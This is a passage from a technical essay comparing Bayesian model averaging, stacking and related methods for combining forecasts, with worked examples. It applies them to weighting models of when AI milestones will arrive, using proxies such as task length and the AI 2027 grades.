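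This defence is right about what BMA's formula means, and it helps whenever the analyst can improve the list of models. It helps less in an M-open problem, where nobody can write down the true model. A check can show that every model is wrong without showing what to replace them with, and a decision-maker may still need a forecast. Biologists have spent decades developing more realistic models of how DNA changes, but errors remain, and Yang and Zhu argue that a good method shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

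Changing the priors also has drawbacks. For evolutionary trees, one proposal is to give some prior probability to a tree in which several species split at the same moment, which is like adding the fair coin to the list. But biologists may find such a split implausible. Another is to make the prior favour shorter branches as the amount of data grows, but a prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the data. Under both proposals, the resulting probabilities depend heavily on the details of the prior.

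It is also unclear what a prior weight means when no model is true. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, suggest reading it as a "pseudo-belief", the weight someone would give the model as a predictor before seeing any data. Steel similarly reads a prior as a belief that the model is a useful proxy. Both readings explain the starting weights, but they don't justify updating them by Bayes' rule. The likelihood in that rule is the probability of the data if the model is true, and no formula turns this into the probability of the data if the model is merely useful.

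### Tempering and bagging the weights

Two methods make BMA's weights less extreme while keeping its list of models. With a *tempered likelihood*, the analyst raises each model's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. If the models have equal prior weights and no parameters to fit, this multiplies the log odds between any two of them by η. With a *bagged posterior*, which Huggins and Miller (2023) propose under the name BayesBag, the analyst makes many bootstrap datasets, calculates BMA's weights for each, and averages the weights.

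In the example with means of −1 and +1, the share of datasets that give one model more than 99% of the weight changes as follows:

| Method | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 82% | 98% |
| Tempered with η = 0.1 | 2% | 82% |
| Bagged | 2% | 2% |

A fixed power only postpones the problem. With η at 0.1, the log odds after 10,000 observations vary as much as BMA's do after 100. An analyst can prevent this by lowering the power as the data grow, but then has to justify how quickly to lower it. Tempering also slows learning when one of the models is true. With η at 0.1, reaching the same evidence takes ten times as many observations. But tempering needs almost no extra computation if the marginal likelihoods are already known.

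Bagging adapts to the data without requiring the user to choose a power. When two models are equally wrong, the resamples usually differ enough that some favour one model and some the other, so the average weight is rarely extreme. But the weights don't settle at one half. In this example, a model's bagged weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all datasets give one of the models a weight of at least 75%. Yang and Zhu report the same spread for a related bootstrap measure in their coin example.

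The main drawback of bagging is computation time. Oelrich and colleagues point out that the analyst may have to refit every model to every bootstrap dataset, which can take very long for complicated models. They suggest testing whether reweighted results from a single fit could replace the refitting. Bagging also needs plenty of data to resample, which forecasters of AI milestones rarely have.

With enough data, a tempered likelihood with a fixed power and a bagged posterior both still favour the single model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would be much closer. Minka's remedy addresses this by treating the mixture's weights as unknown and estimating them from the data. In the same example, suppose every weight from 0 to 1 on the first model is equally likely at the start. After 100 observations, the estimated weight is typically within about 0.08 of one half, and it gets closer as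 the data grow. The analyst has to choose a prior for the weights, and a weight of one half no longer means a 50% probability that the model is true. Stacking reaches nearly the same weights in this example without a prior for them.

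## Stacking predictive distributions

BMA doesn't converge on an equal mixture of the models with means of −1 and +1, even though that mixture is their best combined forecast. Stacking chooses the weights whose mixture scores best on data not used to fit the component models, so none of the models has to be true.

### The algorithm

The version for whole probability distributions comes from Yao and colleagues. With K models and n data points, it has three steps:

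1. For each model and each data point, fit the model to all the other points and record the density it gives to the missing one. This is its leave-one-out prediction, $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$, where $y_{-i}$ means all the data except $y_i$.
2. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximise the total log score of the mixture:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

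3. Fit each model to all the data and mix the resulting predictive distributions with these weights.

Leaving points out matters because a flexible model can fit almost any data it has seen, and would otherwise get too much weight.

Suppose two models give these leave-one-out densities to four data points:

| Data point | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
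| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The log scores add up to −6.73 for model 1 and −7.42 for model 2. A mixture with 66% of the weight on model 1 scores −6.28, which is better than either model alone, because model 2 does well on the one point that model 1 predicted badly. The fourth point does not affect the weights.

If the same pattern occurs ten times over, giving 40 data points, the total score of every possible mixture is ten times as large, and the best weight is still 66%. This is the main difference from *pseudo-BMA*, an older method that uses the same leave-one-out densities but multiplies them together for each model, in place of the marginal likelihood:

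$$w_k\propto\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

With four points, model 1's product is twice model 2's, so its weight is 67%. With 40 points, its product is 2¹⁰ times as large, and its weight is 99.9%. Pseudo-BMA is less sensitive than BMA to the width of the priors, but it also puts nearly all the weight on one model as data accumulate. Yao and colleagues also propose *pseudo-BMA+*, which repeats the calculation many times, randomly reweighting the data points each time, and averages the resulting model weights, much as bagging does. In this example, it would give model 1 a weight of about 80%.

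Finding the stacking weights is easy because the total log score is a *concave* function of the weights, meaning that it never curves upwards. The mixture's density at each data point is linear in the weights, so its logarithm is concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. A search therefore can't get stuck at a peak lower than the maximum.

One simple search starts from equal weights. It divides each data point among the models in proportion to weight times density, makes each model's average share its new weight, and repeats. When the weights stop changing, they satisfy

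$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_j)}=1$$

for every model with a positive weight. For a model with zero weight, the average is at most 1. In other words, a model earns a place only if adding a little of it would improve on the mixture of the others.

### Leave-one-out predictions without refitting

Done directly, the first step would require 24,160 model fits in one of Yao and colleagues' examples, which has 3,020 data points and eight models. They avoid this with *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling*, which needs only one fit per model.

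Fitting a Bayesian model produces a large set of plausible parameter values, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$. These values come from all the data, so they lean towards explaining $y_i$. To undo this, the analyst gives each one an importance ratio $r_s=1/p(y_i\mid\theta_s,M_k)$, which is largest for the values that explain $y_i$ worst. The leave-one-out density is then approximately

$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)\approx\frac{\sum_s r_s\,p(y_i\mid\theta_s,M_k)}{\sum_s r_s}.$$

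Suppose three parameter values give $y_i$ densities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their plain average is 0.33. The ratios are 2, 2.5 and 10, so the corrected estimate is 3/14.5, or 0.21. The third value accounts for 69% of the sum of the ratios. Even with thousands of values, a few that give $y_i$ a very low density can dominate the estimate and make it erratic, which is the method's weakness.

Pareto smoothing reduces this problem. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard description of extreme values, to the largest ratios (the top 20% in Yao and colleagues' preprint) and replaces them with the values expected under the fitted distribution. If the distribution's estimated shape parameter, $\hat k$, exceeds 0.7 for a data point, the approximation is unreliable there, and the analyst should refit the model without that point. In the discussion published with the paper, Haakon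 Bakka and colleagues recommended more caution because $\hat k$ is a rough estimate that depends heavily on the few largest ratios.

### Predictions made only from the past

Leave-one-out prediction suits data whose order doesn't matter. In a time series, it lets a model use observations from after the one it is predicting. Estimating a value for 2024 from those for 2023 and 2025 is much easier than forecasting it from earlier years alone.

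The remedy is to replace each leave-one-out density with $p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},M_k)$, the model's predictive density for each observation given only the earlier ones. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Marco Ferreira, another of the discussants, advised starting the sum after a first batch of observations, because the earliest forecasts depend mostly on the priors. If forecasts are needed several steps ahead, the densities should come from forecasts made equally far ahead, because a model that predicts next month well may predict next year poorly.

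In their reply, Yao and colleagues accepted this approach but pointed out that it averages a model's performance over the whole past, including dates when the model had little data, while the user cares about its performance on the next forecast. The two agree only if the process stays reasonably stable.

### Two models on either side of the truth

The models with means of −1 and +1 have no parameters to fit, so their leave-one-out densities are the same as their ordinary densities. With a true mean of 0, the stacking weights tend to one half each as the number of observations grows, and at 10,000 observations they are typically within 0.008 of one half.

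The expected log score per observation is −1.42 for the true distribution, −1.92 for each model, and −1.54 for the equal mixture. The mixture therefore beats either model by about 0.37, so it typically assigns about 45% more density to the observed outcome.

The mixture is still too wide. Its variance is 2, with 1 from within the models and 1 from the distance between them, while the true variance is 1. Its 90% interval, −2.3 to 2.3, would contain 98% of outcomes. No choice of weights can correct this, because if one model has weight w, the variance is 1 + 4w(1 − w). That is right only when all the weight is on one model, and then the mean is wrong by 1.

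### Good models with zero weight

If a third model with a mean of +0.5 is added and data are plentiful, stacking gives it about 72% of the weight, the model at −1 about 28%, and the model at +1 none. The two original models are equally accurate, but the one at +1 is now redundant. The model at −1 is still needed to balance the new model, which covers the right-hand side better than the model at +1. In the condition given above, the average ratio for the model at +1 is about 0.88, so giving it any weight would make the mixture worse.

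A stacking weight therefore measures what a model adds to the others, not how accurate it is or how likely it is to be true. In an example from the documentation of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, three models predict the number of types of tool in ten Pacific island societies. The most accurate model uses population and contact with other islands, and stacking gives it a weight of 80%. The second most accurate adds an interaction between these two variables and gets zero, because its predictions are nearly the same as the first model's. The least accurate uses population alone and gets 20%. Pseudo-BMA instead follows the order of accuracy, with weights of 79%, 19% and 2%. With only ten societies, the exact stacking weights aren't very reliable, but the overlap between the first two models explains why stacking ranks the second below the third.

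In another example, four models predict the energy content of primate milk. The best of them gets 99% of the weight from stacking and 96% from a method very similar to pseudo-BMA. When the first model, which is much weaker, is listed ten times instead of once, the best model's weight stays at 99% under stacking but falls to 85% under the other method. Stacking therefore doesn't need the dilution priors that Steel describes for BMA, at least when the near-copies give near-identical predictions.

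Zero weights can mislead readers who take them as evidence that a variable has no effect. Yao and colleagues reanalysed 94 observations of voting in US Senate elections, with two highly correlated measures of how well the candidates' positions matched voters' views. They averaged 48 regressions, none of which included both measures. Stacking gave almost no weight to any regression with the first measure, so that measure's combined coefficient was 0.00, compared with −3.05 or −2.01 in regressions that included every variable. This result is reasonable for prediction, but the first measure may still affect votes. Yao and colleagues advise against using stacking to select models.

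Ferreira suggested plotting the models' densities for each observation when BMA gives one model nearly all the weight and stacking gives it much less. The plot shows where another model did better. These points may be outliers that the favoured model can't explain, or periods when the process behaved differently, and either can help the analyst find a better model.

### From point forecasts to distributions

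David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992, and Leo Breiman developed it for regression in 1996. Their methods combined point predictions rather than distributions and chose the weights that minimised the squared error of the leave-one-out predictions. Clarke's comparison with BMA used this kind of stacking. According to the statistician Merlise Clyde, the rule that weights be non-negative and sum to one did not come from any theory, but it worked well in practice.

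Squared error can't determine a sensible distribution because it evaluates only the mean of the combined forecast. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, and eight models have means of 1 through 8, all with the correct variance of 1. Putting 60% on the model at 3 and 40% on the model at 4 gives a mean of 3.4. Putting 66% on the model at 1 and 34% on the model at 8 also gives a mean of about 3.4, although that mixture has almost no density there.

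The economists John Geweke and Gianni Amisano published a better criterion in 2011. Their *prediction pools* combine density forecasts using the weights that would have given the best log score in the past. They dealt only with time series, where each forecast comes before its outcome. Yao and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of data, using Pareto smoothing to keep the computation manageable, and allowed any proper scoring rule in place of the log score.

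### How stacking performed in simulations

Yao and colleagues first tested stacking on the eight models. As the data grow, BMA puts all its weight on the model centered at 3, whose expected log score is 0.08 below that of the true distribution. A 60–40 mixture of the models centered at 3 and 4 scores only about 0.01 below the true distribution. Over 500 simulated datasets, stacking of distributions had a better log score than BMA except when there were very few observations.

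They then fixed the number of observations at 15 and added copies of the model at 4. BMA's forecasts got worse because each copy added to that model's total weight, while stacking's hardly changed. For example, if the 15 observations average 3.4, BMA gives a single model at 4 a weight of about 18%. Ten copies get a combined weight of 69%, even though the model at 3 is closer to the truth.

The next tests used regressions in which 15 variables all affected the outcome. In one version, each of 15 models contained a single variable, so none was the true model. At sample sizes from 5 to 200, stacking predicted new data better than the six alternatives, which included BMA, both forms of pseudo-BMA and choosing the best single model. BMA did about as well as pseudo-BMA. With small samples, BMA also beat choosing one model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample size increased.

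In the other version, the first model contained the first variable, the second contained the first two, and so on, so the largest model was the true one. Most methods eventually gave it all the weight, but BMA did much worse, even with the true model included. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors, which were wide enough to penalise the larger models heavily. This is a fair criticism of how analysts often use BMA, but BMA with better priors might have done well.

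Christopher Franck, a discussant, tested whether sensitivity to priors explained BMA's poor results. He used part of the data to turn vague priors into informative ones before calculating BMA's weights. This made the results less dependent on the original priors but no more accurate, so stacking's advantage seems to come mainly from choosing weights for prediction.

Another test compared stacking with a joint method, similar to Minka's remedy for BMA, that estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. With three one-variable regressions and between 3 and 50 observations, the joint method took about 30 times as long as stacking and predicted worse, because it had too much to estimate from so little data.

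Yao and colleagues found that when a small sample gave fewer than five observations per parameter, the leave-one-out approximation was poor and the stacking weights were unstable.

Yao and colleagues also applied stacking to a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained arsenic, using eight models of whether a household would switch to a safer well. Most of the weight went to a model that lets the effects of distance and arsenic follow flexible curves. A simple model with straight-line effects got 9%, although it is a special case of the flexible one, and the most complicated model got almost nothing. For households very close to a safe well, the flexible model predicted that the chance of switching would fall as the distance grew. They treat this as a flaw, because such curves tend to fluctuate at the edge of the data, and including the simple model made the fall less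 steep in the mixture. The weights are sensible, but the paper doesn't report how well the mixture predicted other households, so the evidence for better forecasts comes from the simulations.

### Objections and replies

Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide reported a case in which stacking overfitted. About half of their 50 data points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest were scattered around a flat line. The 30 candidate models were polynomials of increasing complexity. BMA produced a wildly curved line, and stacking overfitted less severely. A tempered form of BMA, which raises the likelihood to a power chosen from the data, stayed close to the flat line. Stacking did as well with about 80 observations, and ordinary BMA with about 120.

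The reason is that a complex model can average over many bad curves and still give the observed outcomes a high density, so its log score is good even though its average prediction is poor. Yao and colleagues replied that users who care about something other than the log score should choose weights with a different scoring rule. This answers the objection for people who know in advance how they will use the forecast, but it helps less when someone publishes a distribution for others to use. Grünwald and de Heide also had to discard many simulated datasets on which stacking gave no sensible result.

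Robert Winkler and colleagues objected to averaging probabilities. If every component is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, a mixture of different components is usually too wide. They proposed averaging the quantiles instead. With 60% weight on the model at 3 and 40% on the model at 4, this gives exactly the true distribution. It would also be exact for the models at −1 and +1.

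Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) explored other alternatives to mixtures in *Locking and Quacking* because mixtures can have several humps, which is undesirable in some applications. One of their methods multiplies the models' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. For the models at −1 and +1, equal weights again recover the true distribution.

Both rules succeed here because the truth lies halfway between the models. When the models are competing explanations, the outcome may be least likely to fall between their predictions. Averaging the quantiles of the invented models A and B would put the median arrival date at 2046, to which model A gives no probability, and multiplying their densities would rule out every date that either model excludes. A mixture keeps both possibilities in this case, though it is too wide when the truth lies between the models.

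Clyde pointed out that stacking can be as far from the truth as BMA. If the data have a mean of 42 and the candidates' means run from 1 to 8, both methods end up with the model at 8. Stacking also fails when each model includes only one of the relevant variables. If ten unrelated variables affect the outcome equally and each of ten models contains a different one, the weights would be about a tenth each, so the mixture's average prediction would include only a tenth of every effect. Yao and colleagues agreed that stacking can do no better than the best mixture of the candidate models, and said that in such a case they would rather fit one larger model.

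Bakka and colleagues questioned the weights of models that perform equally well. In their study of fish larvae, five spatial models had leave-one-out scores too close to separate, and a few data points decided the ranking. Stacking would still have produced precise-looking weights. Such weights do little harm when the models give similar forecasts. They are a more serious problem when models agree on the existing data but disagree about new conditions, as Draper's six models of the space shuttle's seals did, because the weights then determine the forecast but are based on almost no evidence.

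### Weights that vary with conditions

Ordinary stacking gives each model one weight for all circumstances, but a weather model may be better in winter than in summer. An analyst could stack each season separately, but each set of weights would then rely on less data. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, propose a compromise. If $w_{jk}$ is the weight of model k in group j, they write

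$$w_{jk}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_{m}e^{\alpha_{jm}}},\qquad \alpha_{jk}\sim\text{normal}(\mu_k,\sigma_k),$$

with $\alpha_{jK}$ fixed at zero for the last model. The prior pulls each group's weights towards a shared average, and most strongly in groups with little data. If $\sigma_k$ is zero for every model, all groups have the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If it is very large, each group has its own. The method estimates $\sigma_k$ from the data.

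The weights can also change gradually with a continuous quantity, such as temperature or time. For a process that changes over time, the analyst can count recent forecasts more heavily. One of the paper's applications is a forecast of a US presidential election that uses polls from 50 states over 40 weeks and a prior that gives similar states similar weights.

Weights with too much freedom can overfit by favouring whichever model happened to do best on each data point, which is no guide to which model will do best on the next. The paper therefore recommends letting the weights depend on only a few variables.

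Kenichiro McAlinn, Knut Are Aastveit and Mike West raised a related concern about the 2018 paper. They argued that fixed weights can't adapt when a forecaster improves or deteriorates, and they also asked whether stacking was Bayesian. Yao and colleagues answered that weights could vary over time, with a penalty for sudden changes.

### Bayesian predictive synthesis

McAlinn, Aastveit and West preferred *Bayesian predictive synthesis* (BPS), which treats the forecasts themselves as data. If $h_k$ is the density from forecaster k, the combined forecast is

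$$p(y\mid h_1,\dots,h_K)=\int\alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}h_k(x_k)\,dx_1\cdots dx_K.$$

To simulate an outcome, one draws a value $x_k$ from each forecaster's distribution and passes them to the *synthesis function* α, which gives a distribution for the outcome. If α selects one of the values with fixed probabilities, the result is an ordinary mixture. α can also average the values, correct a forecaster's usual bias or add noise. For the models at −1 and +1, averaging the two draws gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 0.5 recovers the true distribution.

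This flexibility requires the analyst to choose a form for α and estimate it from past outcomes. McAlinn and colleagues report that BPS forecast economic quantities significantly better than BMA and other weighting schemes. Yao and colleagues accepted that BPS allows more kinds of combination, but noted that stacking is easier to compute for complicated models.

In a recent version, a forecaster's weight depends on the outcome, so one forecaster can have the most weight for typical values and another for extremes. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, found a flaw in an earlier method of this kind, which gave each forecaster a bell-shaped weight function and required the maximum heights to sum to one. A forecaster could therefore receive full weight in one region only if the others had zero weight everywhere. When the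 method estimated the widths of the functions from data, they often became so wide that the weights were practically constant.

Matano and Irie replaced the bells with the same exponential formula as in hierarchical stacking, which allows sharp switches. They compared the methods on two simulated problems. In the first, one forecaster was right about the centre of the distribution and the other about the tails. In the second, one was better on the left and the other on the right, but both were biased. The table gives average log scores on 10,000 new outcomes:

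| Problem and number of past outcomes | Constant-weight mixture | Bell-shaped weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and tails, 10 | −2.500 | −2.626 | −2.531 |
| Centre and tails, 1,000 | −2.499 | −2.501 | −2.469 |
| Left and right, 10 | −2.209 | −1.995 | −1.948 |
| Left and right, 1,000 | −2.069 | −1.828 | −1.823 |

The new weights did best in three of the four rows. Most of the large gain in the second problem probably comes from correcting the forecasters' biases, which both BPS methods do and the constant-weight mixture can't. The bell-shaped weights were almost constant there and still came within 0.005 of the new ones after 1,000 outcomes. In the first problem, changing the weights helped by 0.03 with 1,000 outcomes and didn't help with ten. Each row comes from a single simulated dataset.

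Matano and Irie also combined five quantiles that one expert had forecast for the revenue of film programmes at two cinemas. The new method had better log scores than a normal curve fitted to the quantiles, at −0.047 against −0.059 for the first cinema and −0.213 against −0.325 for the second. These scores come from only 26 and 21 programmes, respectively. At the first cinema, a simpler version whose weights turned out nearly constant scored slightly better than the new method, at −0.042.

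### Models written by an AI

Large Language Bayes uses a language model to generate many candidate statistical models from a description of a problem, then fits each one and combines them with BMA. Nobody would expect any of these models to be exactly true, so the problem is M-open. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced BMA with a form of stacking in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*.

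The researchers generated 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks and kept those that ran. The tasks were to predict US counties' expected yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. They fitted the models on 20 counties and tested them on ten. Exact leave-one-out densities were too hard to compute, so they used a lower bound on each. They also added a penalty for weights far from BMA's.

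| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA log score | Stacking log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 76%, 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 59%, 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 67%, 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over two models in each task but predicted about as well as BMA. For hurricanes, it gave almost no weight to the model that BMA had given all the weight, yet the score barely changed.

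The flood results give reason to doubt Bhide and colleagues' view that the wider spread better represents uncertainty about the models. Moving 41% of the weight to a second model left the score unchanged to three decimal places, probably because the two models made almost identical predictions. Both also predicted badly, since a score of −370 over ten counties means that they gave some of the actual losses almost no density. Dividing the weight between two such models makes the forecast look less dependent on one model, but doesn't make it wider or more accurate.

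## Setting weights from evidence before the event has happened

Stacking needs scored predictions, but predictions of when an AI milestone will first arrive can't be scored until it does. Until then, every set of weights has the same total score, so stacking can't choose between them. The arrival provides a single data point, and stacking would put all the weight on whichever model had given it the highest density, but by then nobody needs the forecast. An analyst can update on the fact that the milestone hasn't arrived yet, but in Epoch AI's case this would barely have changed the weights. An analyst who wants weights based on data therefore has to score the models on something else.

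### Scoring models on other quantities

Many timeline models also predict quantities that forecasters can check every few months, such as training compute, benchmark results, task length and company revenue. If x is one of these proxies and T is the arrival date, model k's forecast is

$$p(T\mid M_k)=\int p(T\mid x,M_k)\,p(x\mid M_k)\,dx.$$

A score on x tests only the second factor, the model's forecast of the proxy, and not the first, which links the proxy to the milestone. In the biological anchors model, all six anchors used the same projections of spending and hardware prices, so they would have scored identically on those projections, even though their compute requirements differed by 13 orders of magnitude. In the 2025 task-length forecast, even knowing future task lengths perfectly would not have settled whether a superhuman coder needed a task length of six weeks or ten years.

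For skill at forecasting a proxy to carry over to forecasting the milestone's date, errors in the proxy forecast must account for a large part of the error in the date, or the models that forecast the proxy well must also tend to link it to the milestone more accurately. The models must give probabilities for the same proxy, several years ahead if the milestone is several years away. The process must also be stable enough that the models keep roughly the same ranking over time.

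The choice of proxy matters too, because the same forecasters can be too optimistic on one proxy and too pessimistic on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Their forecast for AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure.

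Having many questions can also give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Weights based on these results would favour the company leaders. But all the questions come from one period of fast progress, when anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have done well on most of them, so for setting weights they are closer to one observation than to dozens.

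### Two accounts that fit the same past

Even a long and accurate record on a proxy can leave the weights undetermined. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares two explanations of METR's task-length trend. In the simple one, task length keeps doubling at a steady pace. In the other, task length grows because compute grows, and will grow more slowly when compute growth slows.

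Their compute-based model has two equations. Task length Y depends on effective compute AC, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow in step, both causes of longer task lengths are proportional to the growth of total research compute R = C + E. Task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies a constant ratio c between them:

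$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt}=c\,\frac{d\log R}{dt}.$$

If compute growth halves, the growth of task length halves too.

Whitfill and his co-authors tested one consequence of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same and only compute varies, so the logarithm of task length should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. They call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line seems to flatten at the top.

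They then applied the ratio to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On those projections, AI would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth happens after the slowdown. Suppose task length doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone three doublings away in 2028 arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

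The two accounts give practically the same density p to every observation from 2019 to 2025. A mixture with weight w on the first therefore has density wp + (1 − w)p = p, whatever w is, so stacking cannot determine w from these data and BMA leaves the prior weights unchanged. Under OpenAI's projections, the two forecasts will not diverge until about 2028. Until then, the weights have to come from a judgment about whether compute causes the trend and whether growth in compute will slow.

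Evidence about causes can help set the weights before the forecasts diverge. The compute-based model assumes that experiments, rather than researchers' time, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without extra compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on this assumption. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times as fast to produce this doubling, if labour and experiments matter about equally. In Whitfill and his co-authors' main model, faster researchers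 would not speed up progress.

This is a good reason to lower the weight on the compute-only model, but not to raise the weight on the simple trend, which didn't predict a doubling of the pace either. The evidence favours a third model, in which AI labour matters. It is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' AI models are included. The compute-only model also depends on experimental compute as well as training compute, so growth in training compute alone can't refute it.

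### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has used proxies to check its AI 2027 scenario. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 it graded 15 predictions about 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about 20 billion dollars a year against a prediction of 18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

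The average depends on how one groups the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so this gave compute nearly half the weight. The AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58–66%. It repeated the exercise in August, dropping some predictions whose dates had passed and grading public and internal AI systems separately, and put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

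To turn a pace into a date, the AI Futures Project stretches the scenario's timetable. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, or 2025.25, and had coding fully automated at the start of 2027, so the new date is

$$2025.25+\frac{2027-2025.25}{\text{pace}}.$$

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average over categories | April 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 |
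| 75% | February, mean over predictions, and August, central figure | August 2027 |
| 84% | February, median over predictions | May 2027 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | March 2027 |

In February alone, the choice of average moved the date by almost a year. The formula also assumes the pace will stay constant. The AI Futures Project expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this with its own model moved the February date from late 2027 to mid-2028.

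The grade is a useful check on whether events resemble the scenario, but it can't be used to set the weights of a mixture. AI 2027 is a single path without probabilities, so its predictions have no log score, and nobody graded a rival path on the same 15 quantities. A pace of 75% could mean that the growth shape was wrong, that the shape was right but the parameters were too fast, or that the starting values were too high. Task length, for example, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the forecasters' original graph, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of software research was behind mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its starting value.

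Grading the components of the 2025 mixture separately would have been the right kind of test, but nine months after the forecast's starting point was too early for it. At that point, the exponential component predicts a task length of 60 minutes and the superexponential one 65 minutes, both excluding the extra speed-up from AI research. No task-length test is precise enough to tell these apart, although the two components imply very different dates for long tasks.

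Grades on proxies can also reverse quickly. In August, AI's speed-up of software research was much further behind the scenario than the other metrics. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that a closely related quantity, AI's speed-up of overall progress, was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Even if an analyst has a proxy that every model predicts and that is clearly relevant to the date, weights estimated from a short record may forecast worse than equal weights. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages have repeatedly beaten more sophisticated schemes. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the record of theoretically optimal weights as poor.

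The usual explanation is estimation error. Take two unbiased point forecasts, and let w be the weight on the first. The variance of the combined error is

$$V(w)=V(w^*)+v\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

where w* is the best weight and v is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights lose v(½ − w*)². Estimated weights lose v times the average squared error of the estimate, so they are better only if the data can locate w* more closely than a guess of one half does.

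For example, suppose the two forecasts' errors have variances of 1 and 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5. The best weight on the first is 60%, which gives a combined variance of 0.8, compared with 0.8125 for equal weights. If the errors are normal and the analyst estimates the weight by regression on n past outcomes, estimation error adds 0.8/(n − 2) to the expected squared error. With ten outcomes this is 0.1, eight times the 0.0125 that the best weight gains over equal weights. The estimated weight is better than equal weights on average only with more than 66 outcomes.

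*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusually large test of estimated weights. It combined many research teams' weekly quantile forecasts for each US state, one to four weeks ahead. The simple method took the median of the teams' values at each quantile level. The trained methods used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. These methods combine quantiles rather than form mixtures, but the problem of estimating the weights is the same.

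While the researchers were developing the methods, up to April 2021, the trained versions did better than the simple median for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing the methods and tracked their performance until March 2022. In that period the trained versions still did better for deaths but much worse for cases. Their average score for cases, where lower is better, was about 2,005 points higher than the simple median's for one version and 2,387 points higher for the other.

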